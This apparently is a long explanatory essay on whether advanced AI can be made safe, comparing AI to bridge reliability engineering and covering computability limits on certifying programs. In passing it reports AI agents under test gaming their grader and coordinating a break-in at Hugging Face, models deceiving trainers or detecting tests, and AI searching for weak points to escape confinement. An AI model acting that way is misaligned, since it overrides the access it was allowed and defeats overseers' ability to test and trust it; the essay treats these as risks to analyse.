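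To explain how something can be possible and still out of reach, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks that with this book, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Training a network involves sending a correction signal backwards through the layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Early networks mostly used a function called the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Leaving aside the other numbers that multiply the signal, ten layers of sigmoids shrink it to at most (1/4)^10, or about a millionth of its original size. A simpler function, max(*x*, 0), has a slope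 of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal for those inputs. Researchers took decades to discover this function, test it and adopt it widely.

The example shows that a simple solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but not that alignment has one. Yudkowsky gives little argument that the textbook could be written, and Yampolskiy would say that it would contain no solution to the control problem.

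Researchers found the better function because a failed neural network did them no harm and they could try again. Yudkowsky thinks people will lose this advantage when they first run an AI that can kill everyone, which he calls the "first critical try". Suppose each attempt to align such a system has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. This calculation leaves out what people would learn from each failure, which would improve the odds further. Yampolskiy thinks each attempt has no chance of success, so on his view more attempts would not help.

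Yudkowsky adds a time limit. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so one careful company can't solve the problem by waiting. In 2022 he wrote that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI has since called for an international halt, which is aimed at that difficulty.

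If Yudkowsky is right, a halt could end once researchers had used the time to write some of the textbook, but on Yampolskiy's view it should never end. Governments could agree to a halt without deciding which of them is right, but they would have to decide before they could say what would allow work to resume.

### Ordinary engineering

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on a first critical try that comes with little warning and allows no recovery. People who trust ordinary engineering doubt this premise more than they doubt that AI can do harm. LeCun's joke about a car without brakes assumed that competent engineers would put the brakes in. Narayanan and Kapoor make a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without technical breakthroughs or drastic new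 policies.

They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt a technology slowly where mistakes are costly. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. This was partly because the tool took account of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful. Problems like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and the caution gives people time to find the faults. Similarly, self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual improvement because their makers could not let them learn by crashing.

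Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate new uses of AI that turn out to be dangerous. Automated trading, for example, may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged. Regulators then adopted new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. For catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. They do not dwell on the opposite risk, which is that rules written after each accident would come too late if AI is not normal.

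Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. The break-in at Hugging Face has since tested this part of their reasoning. The OpenAI models that broke in were still under test, so no customer's caution could have slowed them down. On the other hand, the break-in was serious but survivable, and OpenAI and others could study it afterwards. People who trust ordinary engineering expect this kind of failure.

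Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they say they don't know what will come after the fairly advanced AI they describe. They don't claim that ordinary engineering would make a superintelligence safe. Part of their disagreement with MIRI is therefore about which machines people will build. A reader could accept that hospitals and regulators will keep the AI Narayanan and Kapoor describe under control and still fear the AI Yudkowsky has in mind.

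Hanania is the most optimistic of the people in the table. He calls alignment "a process, not an endpoint" and thinks commentators understate the case for optimism. On his view, work can continue without a finished theory. This fits engineering well, since bridges always need maintenance too. But Hanania's view requires people to survive every failure so that they can make repairs, and Yudkowsky expects a failure that they can't survive.

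### Huang's conditional

Jensen Huang has described the fear that AI will end humanity as "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Two months later, he agreed with people who hold that fear about what would follow if they were right. In an interview with Ezra Klein, which The New York Times published on 23 September 2026, he said that if AI companies said there was simply no way to contain their experiments, the labs would have to close because the damage to humanity would be too great. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* gives his full answer.

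Huang thus agrees that the labs should close if nobody can contain these systems, but he denies that nobody can. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he thought the break-in at Hugging Face revealed two engineering problems. Testers had to isolate the agents properly, which he called containment, and someone had to tell the software which ways of reaching its goal were off limits, which he called alignment. He expects the labs to solve both. MIRI believes that nobody knows how to solve the second for a superintelligence, and so wants a halt. They disagree about whether the labs can solve these problems, but far less than one might expect about what to do if the labs can't.

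The conditional is hard to apply because "cannot contain" may mean that no method could ever work or that the labs are failing at present. Huang's words in the interview suggest the first meaning, under which a lab could let its models escape repeatedly without ever admitting that containment was impossible. Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia advirtió* (2026) uses the second, weaker meaning in its headline, where labs that can't control their models must close. This would be a more useful rule, because a regulator could close a lab after a serious escape and let it reopen once it had shown that its containment worked.

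Huang demanded much more safety work, even though he thinks the talk of doom is nonsense. Like LeCun and Hanania, he used a vehicle as his example, but he used it to argue for stopping. He said a robotaxi should not be on the road if it may meet a situation its engineers have not solved, especially since developers train these vehicles instead of programming them with fixed rules. He also said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that ratio.

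His company sells chips to the labs, so his denial that the danger is real suits its interests. The promise to close the labs if he turns out to be wrong deserves more attention because it does not suit those interests.

### What the probabilities are worth

Many people state their position as a probability. Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 99.999999%, which leaves one chance in 100 million that it doesn't. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by the end of the century was 0.38%. In the survey of 1,580 researchers, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2024 and published in 2026, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

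A number like this usually combines two judgements. If a catastrophe can come only from superintelligence, then

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(someone builds it) × *P*(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

A 50% estimate of the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone doesn't show whether the person giving it believes safety is impossible. Someone who believed that any superintelligence would kill everyone, because safety is impossible, would say 50% if they gave governments an even chance of preventing one from being built. So would someone who was sure that somebody would build one and thought alignment had an even chance of working.

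The formula is also hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's figure. If he thinks there is even a 1% chance that people will refrain from building superintelligence, his total can't be higher than 99%. Either he has almost no hope that people will follow his advice, or he means the figure to apply only if somebody builds superintelligence. Even then, one chance in 100 million implies far more confidence than his informal arguments can support, because the chance that one of them contains a mistake must be much greater.

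Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures in general, arguing that the people who give them have no special knowledge to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to work out whether an asteroid will hit the earth, but someone forecasting extinction through AI has no earlier cases and no tested theory. Huang made much the same objection to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, saying that a number does not become scientific just because it comes from a scientist. He reminded Klein that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be bad advice. That is some evidence that Hinton overestimates how fast AI will advance, but it has little to do with whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

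Narayanan and Kapoor also show how the wording of a question can mislead. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Differences in wording among press reports also obscure what Hinton's estimate measures. Axios reports it as the chance of extinction, Infobae as the chance of social collapse and Dina as the chance of "societal destruction".

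These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but weaker reasons to ignore the judgements they express, because anyone deciding whether to build or halt must judge how likely disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities, but they also judge likelihood when they call their forecast what they see as "the median outcome". A decision may not need a precise figure either. If the acceptable risk of extinction were one in 10,000, even the superforecasters' figure could be ten times too high and the risk would still be unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that a guess with no basis could be wrong by a factor of a million, but it could be too low as well as too high, so the objection supports carrying on no more than it supports stopping.

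### Whom the charge fits

Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen do say that safe advanced AI is impossible, if "advanced AI" means superintelligence or machines that can sustain themselves. Even Yampolskiy doesn't say this about AI in general. He is like an engineer who approves of footbridges but says nobody will ever build a bridge across an ocean. MIRI explicitly denies that safety is impossible, and Evan Hubinger said only that Anthropic had no plan yet.

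The AI Impacts survey suggests, indirectly, that the same is true of researchers more widely. Most of those who wanted safety research to have a higher priority presumably thought it could achieve something. And a researcher who expects superintelligence and puts the chance of disaster at 10% must think things will probably go well.

A critic could repair the claim by weakening it to "nobody currently knows how to make superintelligence safe." Many more researchers, including Yudkowsky and Hubinger, would agree with that. But the engineer in the comparison would also have to make the weaker claim. An engineer who said in 1700 that nobody knew how to build a safe bridge with a one-mile span would have been right, and if a town had ignored him and started building, the bridge would have collapsed.

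## What makes a bridge safe, and whether it carries over to AI

No bridge is free of risk. Engineers make bridges safe only in the sense that they keep the chance of collapse low enough for the public to accept. Whether the comparison holds for AI therefore depends on how engineers estimate that chance and whether anyone could do the same for AI.

### How engineers put a number on safety

The load on part of a bridge is the force that traffic, wind and the bridge's own weight exert on it, and the part's resistance is the force it can bear. The part fails if the load exceeds the resistance. For decades American engineers guarded against this with a safety factor: they made the resistance at least a fixed multiple of the expected load. Code writers chose the multiples by judgement, as the engineer Dennis Mertz explains in *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), a column in the concrete bridge magazine ASPIRE.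 Very few bridges fell, so the multiples were evidently big enough, but nobody knew how safe the bridges were.

A safety factor compares expected values and ignores how far the real ones may stray from them. From the late 1970s, codes began to treat load and resistance as random variables, each with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The margin of safety is the resistance minus the load. If the two are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the Federal Highway Administration's *LTBP Bridge Performance Primer* (2013) gives the reliability index as

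β = (*μ*<sub>R</sub> − *μ*<sub>Q</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>Q</sub>²)

where *μ*<sub>R</sub> and *μ*<sub>Q</sub> are the mean resistance and mean load, and *σ*<sub>R</sub> and *σ*<sub>Q</sub> are their standard deviations. The index counts how many standard deviations lie between the expected margin and failure. The probability of failure is 1 − Φ(β), where Φ(β) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below β.

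Suppose a girder has a mean resistance of 150 units with a standard deviation of 15, and the greatest load in its lifetime has a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 11. The expected margin is 65, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²), or about 18.6. The reliability index is therefore 65/18.6, or about 3.5, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 4,000.

If the engineers know less, so that both standard deviations double, the ratio of resistance to load stays the same, but the index falls to about 1.75 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 25. The engineers could get back to 3.5 by raising the mean resistance from 150 to 215, if the standard deviations stayed at their doubled values. They can therefore make up for uncertainty with extra strength, provided they know roughly how large the uncertainty is.

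AASHTO (2010), the association of state highway officials that writes the American bridge code, sets a target reliability index of 3.5 for the code's main strength requirement. This corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year design life, or 2.7 in a million per year.

### Where the target comes from

The target applies to a single member, such as one girder, not to a whole bridge. Engineers can break girders in a laboratory, but they have little data on whole bridges failing. When one girder begins to give way, the concrete deck can pass that girder's load to its neighbours, so a typical bridge is much less likely to collapse than the target suggests.

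The engineers who wrote the code analysed a sample of bridges designed by an older method and found that a member had, on average, about a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing. They adopted that average as their target, rather than deriving one from a principle about how much risk the public should bear. Mertz also gives two lower levels of reliability that engineers accept.

| Reliability index | Chance that a member fails | Where engineers accept it |
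|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 | New bridges |
| 2.5 | 6 in 1,000 | Existing bridges, when rating the heaviest loads they may carry |
| 1.5 | 6 in 100 | Some existing short bridges |

Mertz says that engineers don't consider even the short bridges unsafe, but still asks how safe is safe enough. The level of risk accepted for bridges is largely a habit that has worked. People could put a number on it because they had thousands of standing bridges to learn from, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

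The calculation also depends on other kinds of knowledge. Engineers know what a bridge has to carry. They can measure the strength of steel from samples and predict how a beam bends from well-tested physics. They can analyse the parts separately and then work out how they behave together. When a bridge fails, it fails in one place, and investigators can study the wreck before anyone builds another like it.

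Engineers don't assume that the numbers carry over even from one kind of bridge to another. The original calibration covered girder bridges. ASPIRE's *Calibration of Rating Factors for Segmental Bridges* describes a separate research project to calibrate ratings for concrete segmental bridges, which builders assemble from short sections.

Knowledge of this kind can also go out of date. On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. The NTSB (2025), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the bridge's risk had been almost 30 times the accepted threshold for a critical bridge. Ships had become larger and more numerous since the Key Bridge opened, according to Automotive Logistics. Engineers had developed a way to calculate the risk after the Sunshine Skyway disaster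 in Florida in 1980. The bridge's owner had never done the calculation, according to gCaptain's *NTSB*, a report on the same findings.

### What engineers learned at Quebec

Bridge engineers learned part of what they know from disasters. The Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence River was to be the longest cantilever bridge in the world, with two arms reaching out from piers on either side to hold up a middle span. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, a leading American bridge builder, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet for sound engineering reasons. On 29 August 1907, the unfinished bridge collapsed and killed 75 men (Griggs, 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*).

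The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the buckling of the lower chords, the long steel members along the bottom of the structure. The designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight and never corrected the figure. They had also allowed higher stresses in the steel than any earlier practice supported. The commissioners found that nobody involved in the general design had realised how little data they had, and that nobody had carried out the experiments they needed. They did not accuse Cooper or the designing engineer of neglect or of lacking ordinary professional knowledge.

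Engineers saw warning signs before the collapse. A case study from UNC Charlotte describes how a bend in one chord grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in less than two weeks, while the engineers argued over whether the steel had arrived bent. On the day of the collapse, Cooper telegraphed from New York to the contractor's office in Pennsylvania that no one should add load to the bridge. Managers there decided to wait until morning, and the bridge fell at about the time their meeting ended.

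The commissioners concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. But they wrote that engineers could build one that would "unquestionably be safe" by using considerably more metal. As in the girder example, extra strength would make up for missing knowledge. Engineers began again with a new design, but its middle span fell in 1916 and killed 13 more people, as Brady notes in *The Quebec Bridge collapse*. They finished the bridge in 1917, and it still stands.

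After the first collapse, the journal *Engineering News* predicted that people would cite the collapse for decades as "an unanswerable proof of the unreliability of engineers and their work". That would have been a mistake, but it was also a mistake to rely on ordinary practice in 1906. Ordinary practice makes bridges safe when engineers already understand that kind of bridge, and this one was too far beyond what they had built before.

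The commissioners could say that a safe bridge was possible before anyone had designed one, because they knew that adding metal would make a bridge safer. AI developers have no obvious equivalent. The closest may be to build less capable systems or give them less power to act, but developers have strong commercial reasons not to do either.

### The same conditions for AI

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, lists the conditions for high-reliability engineering in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He was partly answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the best safety practices of other engineering professions. Byrnes thinks those practices are the bare minimum for AGI, but that nobody yet knows how to apply them.

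An engineer needs to know what a thing is supposed to do in every situation that matters. Byrnes's example of an AGI that founds and runs a company doesn't meet this condition, because much of the AGI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. One answer is to specify only what it must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a clever system that followed a list of prohibitions to the letter would find loopholes. If it followed the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to make a system obey either one reliably.

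Byrnes may underrate the 300 pages. Detailed examples can teach a person the spirit of a rule, and they may do the same for an AI system. One commenter on his post pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should respond to questions about medicine or requests for a bioweapon. Another suggested specifying unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible. For instance, if lightning must never strike a machine, its designers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms. This is easier than specifying everything the machine should do, but the designers still have to anticipate the dangerous states.

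In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim gives the example of a metal rod rated for a certain load, time and range of temperatures. The rod fails if it bends too far within those limits, and testers can say it has passed only because they have defined failure. Commenters objected that grizzly bears have no safety standard either, yet people can sensibly discuss when a bear is safe, and that almost everyone would call an AI unsafe if it killed 99% of life on earth. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe or unsafe whether or not anyone knows it. He then narrowed his claim to say that nobody can reasonably call a system safe in some respect without an idea of what would make it unsafe in that respect.

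OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly meets this demand. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is like defining what counts as a bridge collapse. A company would also have to list the conditions under which it expects no such harm to give the equivalent of a bridge's rated load.

Engineers must also know those conditions for a bridge. Byrnes compares testing AI in safe surroundings to testing a car on a dry, warm indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99% of the time on the track and fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models have the same weakness, since they can do a particular thing very reliably in a particular situation, but people keep finding unusual inputs that make them break their rules. Ships in Baltimore outgrew a bridge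 over several decades, but AGIs that invented new technologies could change their own surroundings much faster, and their designers could not have tested them in those new surroundings beforehand.

Engineers who understand why something works can sometimes predict how it will behave in conditions they have never tested. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They tested it for heat, radiation and other conditions but could not test it in that atmosphere, and it worked the first time. Such teams compare many measurements with their calculations, and a mismatch can reveal something they have overlooked even if nothing breaks. So the lack of a full trial does not by itself make a machine unsafe. AI developers, however, have no comparable theory to make up for missing tests. The reliability engineer whose review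 MIRI published makes a similar complaint, that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of a plant, while AI companies have benchmarks.

The reviewer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until an emergency. People can usually repair an evident failure, unless it is catastrophic. Some AI tests give a model a chance to deceive its trainers, and if it does, the failure is evident. But if the trainers then train the model to pass such tests, it may learn to deceive them more skilfully, which would hide the failure.

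Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training. This works less well if a model can detect that it is being tested. David Robinson, who used to oversee safety reports at OpenAI, warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in actual use, The Straits Times reports.

### A load does not look for the weak point

The formula for the reliability index assumes that load and resistance are independent. This is reasonable for a bridge, because lorries do not seek out the girder with a bad weld. Suppose, though, that something pressed hardest wherever the bridge was weakest. If *ρ* is the correlation between load and resistance, the bottom of the fraction becomes

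√(*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>Q</sub>² − 2*ρσ*<sub>R</sub>*σ*<sub>Q</sub>).

With *ρ* = 0, the girder in the earlier example has an index of about 3.5. With *ρ* = −1, the load is always greatest where the resistance is least. The denominator then rises from 18.6 to 26, so the index falls to 2.5. The chance of failure rises from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 160, although the average strength and average load are unchanged.

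An AI system can search for weak points and try many times. If one approach in 10,000 gets through a safeguard, 100,000 independent random attempts will almost certainly include a success, even though any single attempt will almost certainly fail. A system that learns from its failures needs fewer attempts.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were searching in this way. According to Mother Jones, some of the test problems OpenAI had given them were impossible to solve, and the agents found ways to cheat and looked for ways to trick the automated system that graded their answers. Hundreds of them coordinated the attack as part of that effort. Wanting a good test score isn't malicious, but it gave the agents a reason to look for gaps in whatever stood in their way, and a load on a bridge never has such a reason.

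This distinguishes AI from bridges more than from engineering as a whole. Byrnes includes adversaries among the things high-reliability engineers plan for, and people who design locks or secure computer networks expect someone to look for weak points. AI developers can learn from them, but burglars and hackers succeed far more often than bridges collapse.

### Industries that began without the knowledge

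Aviation and nuclear power did not meet all these conditions at first either. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that AI should follow these industries, which came to rely on redundancy, constant monitoring, and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict rules over decades, as the industry learned from failures. She wants AI to have a confidential database of near misses like aviation's, and she thinks safety work on present systems can build the institutions that later systems will need.

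She and a colleague also reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. This is more evidence against the claim that AI safety researchers think safety is impossible, since few people would test solutions to a problem they thought was unsolvable.

Nuclear engineers also worked with gaps in their knowledge. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that yielded 15 megatons when the bomb's designers expected 6. The fallout killed people, though accounts differ on how many, and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Scientists survived this terrible mistake and could find out what had gone wrong.

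Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They could not learn from such a failure, so they calculated the risk before testing a bomb. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided in advance to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. Byrnes notes that testing gradually larger bombs would not have been a safe alternative, because a successful test would not have shown whether the next bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

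Kasirzadeh's proposals suit failures that people can survive and study. For a failure that kills everyone, AI developers would need something like the physicists' calculation, and they don't have the theory to do one. She acknowledges that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, but thinks the same gradual process could guide AI standards.

AI also lacks some of the institutions that make aviation safe. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and OpenAI has published its own plan for regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan and concluded that most of what it needed to function did not exist yet, including measurement methods, defined thresholds, and organisations to assess the systems.

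### Layers of safeguards

The layers of safeguards that Robinson recommends would let engineers tolerate some ignorance about each part. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that something disables all three at once, the chance of disaster is slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and adding more layers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

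When the first chord buckled at Quebec, the load shifted to the matching chord on the other side of the bridge, which buckled too because it had the same faulty design. Copies of an AI model may also fail together because they share a flaw. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre were aligned, engineers could use the majority to guard against the rest, just as they build reliable systems from unreliable components. That would work if the failures were independent, but the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that they would be.

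Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes letting a neural network drive a car while a much simpler program blocks any command that would break the safety rules. Engineers can check the simple program thoroughly, so they don't have to understand the network. They can do this for a car because they can write down most of what a car must not do. For an AI that runs a company, they could limit its spending or its access to computers, but they could not write a rule against every harmful business decision.

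Adding layers also takes money and time. Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud computing systems, said that once a system is about 99.9% reliable, each further improvement becomes far more expensive. Its builders must also leave out features and make changes more slowly. A company racing its competitors would find that hard to accept. Byrnes doubts that any AI company has the ability, culture, time or even desire to do such rigorous engineering.

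### Cars without seatbelts

Hanania's comparison of AI security incidents to crash tests without seatbelts is easier to assess if one separates two probabilities:

*P*(harm) = *P*(the system attempts harm) × *P*(the safeguards fail, if it does).

A test without safeguards shows only how often a model attempts harm. If a model attempted something harmful in 30% of test runs, and safeguards would stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance of harm would be 0.03% per run. Reporting the risk as 30% would overstate it by a factor of 1,000, and Hanania is right to object to that kind of reasoning.

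A frightening test of an AI without safeguards is still useful, because it shows how much depends on the safeguards. Bridge engineers similarly study what happens when a part is missing or damaged. The Federal Highway Administration describes a residual strength factor, which is the strength of the damaged structure divided by its strength when intact. If the factor is close to zero, the structure depends almost entirely on the damaged part, and inspectors should watch that part closely.

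The comparison with seatbelts works less well for the second probability. A more capable AI may be better at getting past the same safeguard, whereas a more powerful engine doesn't make a car's seatbelt weaker. Some safeguards were in place during the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is evidence about how well they hold, but we can't tell from one incident how often they fail.

### How much risk would be acceptable

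Even if engineers could measure the risk from AI, someone would still have to decide how much to accept. The reviewer published by MIRI gives figures from other industries. A well-run oil refinery routinely accepts, from any single source, at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space mission, but astronauts know the odds and choose to go. About 1% of crewed launches have actually failed. Companies demand far lower probabilities when an accident could poison a nearby city, and the reviewer says mature industries do not begin operations if they can't reach the required level.

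In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Even 5% is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The reviewer admits that the survey figure isn't directly comparable with an industrial one, because it covers a whole field rather than one project in one year and leaves out the benefits of AI.

The reviewer's rough guess is that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5%, the most favourable of these guesses would lower it to 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit. These guesses may be badly wrong, but the reviewer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all its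 precautions.

### How far AI resembles a bridge

Some AI systems come fairly close to meeting a bridge engineer's conditions. The makers of a program that only looks for tumours in X-rays can define a mistake, test the program on the kinds of image it will be given, and correct it after a failure. A hospital that changes its scanners may have to test the program again, as Baltimore should have reassessed its bridge when ships got bigger. The comparison with bridges is reasonable for systems like this, but it doesn't currently hold for superintelligence, so a critic can't use the safety of bridges to show that superintelligence will be safe.

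Most of what is missing is knowledge, which people may acquire. Engineers did not understand large steel columns in 1907, but they learned. The other difference is that a capable AI system may search for weak points in whatever confines it, and better knowledge would not by itself change that. Unlike bridge engineers, AI developers would have to build either confinement that withstands this search or a system that would not try to get out.

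## Why no procedure can certify every program

Before switching on a highly capable AI system, its developers would want to know it was safe. One argument that they can never be sure comes from the theory of computation, so it doesn't depend on how good current methods are. An AI system is a computer program, and no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. Mathematicians accept this result, and its proof is short. People disagree about how much it matters for the particular programs developers might build.

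### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten and stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Running the program is not enough, because this gives an answer only if the program halts. If it is still running after a thousand years, it might halt later or never.

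Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a procedure existed, and call it *H*. A programmer could then write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If *H* outputs "halts", *G* runs for ever, and if *H* outputs "never halts", *G* stops. When *G* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *G*.

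*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares *H* to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up his own entry and does the opposite.

### From halting to harm

Anyone who had a checker that correctly labeled every program safe or unsafe could use it to solve the halting problem.

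1. Choose any program *M* and any input *w*.
2. Write a new program *P* that runs *M* on *w* in isolation, so that *M* can't affect the outside world. If *M* halts, *P* then does something harmful.
3. If *M* halts on *w*, *P* is unsafe. If *M* runs for ever, *P* never reaches the harmful step, so *P* is safe.
4. Give *P* to the checker. The label "unsafe" means that *M* halts on *w*, and "safe" means that it doesn't.
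5. Since *M* and *w* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect checker.

A program can be short and clear and still be one that nobody knows how to certify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Searches up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> have found none, but the conjecture remains unproven, so nobody can currently certify that the safe will stay shut. A proof would settle this case, but no single procedure can settle every case like it.

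In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the difficulty extends beyond harm to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has that property. The property might be "never harms anyone", "always replies in French" or "is superintelligent". The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

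### Superintelligence as an arbitrary program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to superintelligence and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and an early version with the same title had been online since 2016. The Max Planck Society announced the result under an even broader title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, but the text of the announcement gives the narrower finding that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

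To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues had to assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They inferred that predicting what the machine will do is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

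The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about the particular program they are working on. Mathematicians can prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, remarks that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

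CSER also rejects the added assumption. Developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and an AI that can run any program need not do so. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work out for reasons that others can often understand.

This reply needs a qualification, because even a single fixed program can raise the same problem through its inputs. Suppose a program carries out any instructions it receives and lets them affect the outside world. No procedure can sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless. AI agents that write and run code on request resemble such a program. But developers already know that it isn't safe on every input, and they can limit what the instructions are able to affect. At the extreme, a program that ran all instructions in isolation and discarded the results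 would be harmless but useless.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that people could use only programs they can check. They acknowledged that computer scientists verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but thought that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. One of their reasons is that developers would write it in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. That reason is weak, because programmers write nearly all software in such languages, including software they have proved correct. Their other reason, that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, is more serious, because a proof that it was safe would have to cover how the world might respond.

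They also admitted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubted the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER partly agrees, since it says a program may be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

### Checkers that refuse safe programs

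Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Few safety inspectors work to such an exact standard. Inspectors can reject some safe programs as long as they approve no unsafe ones.

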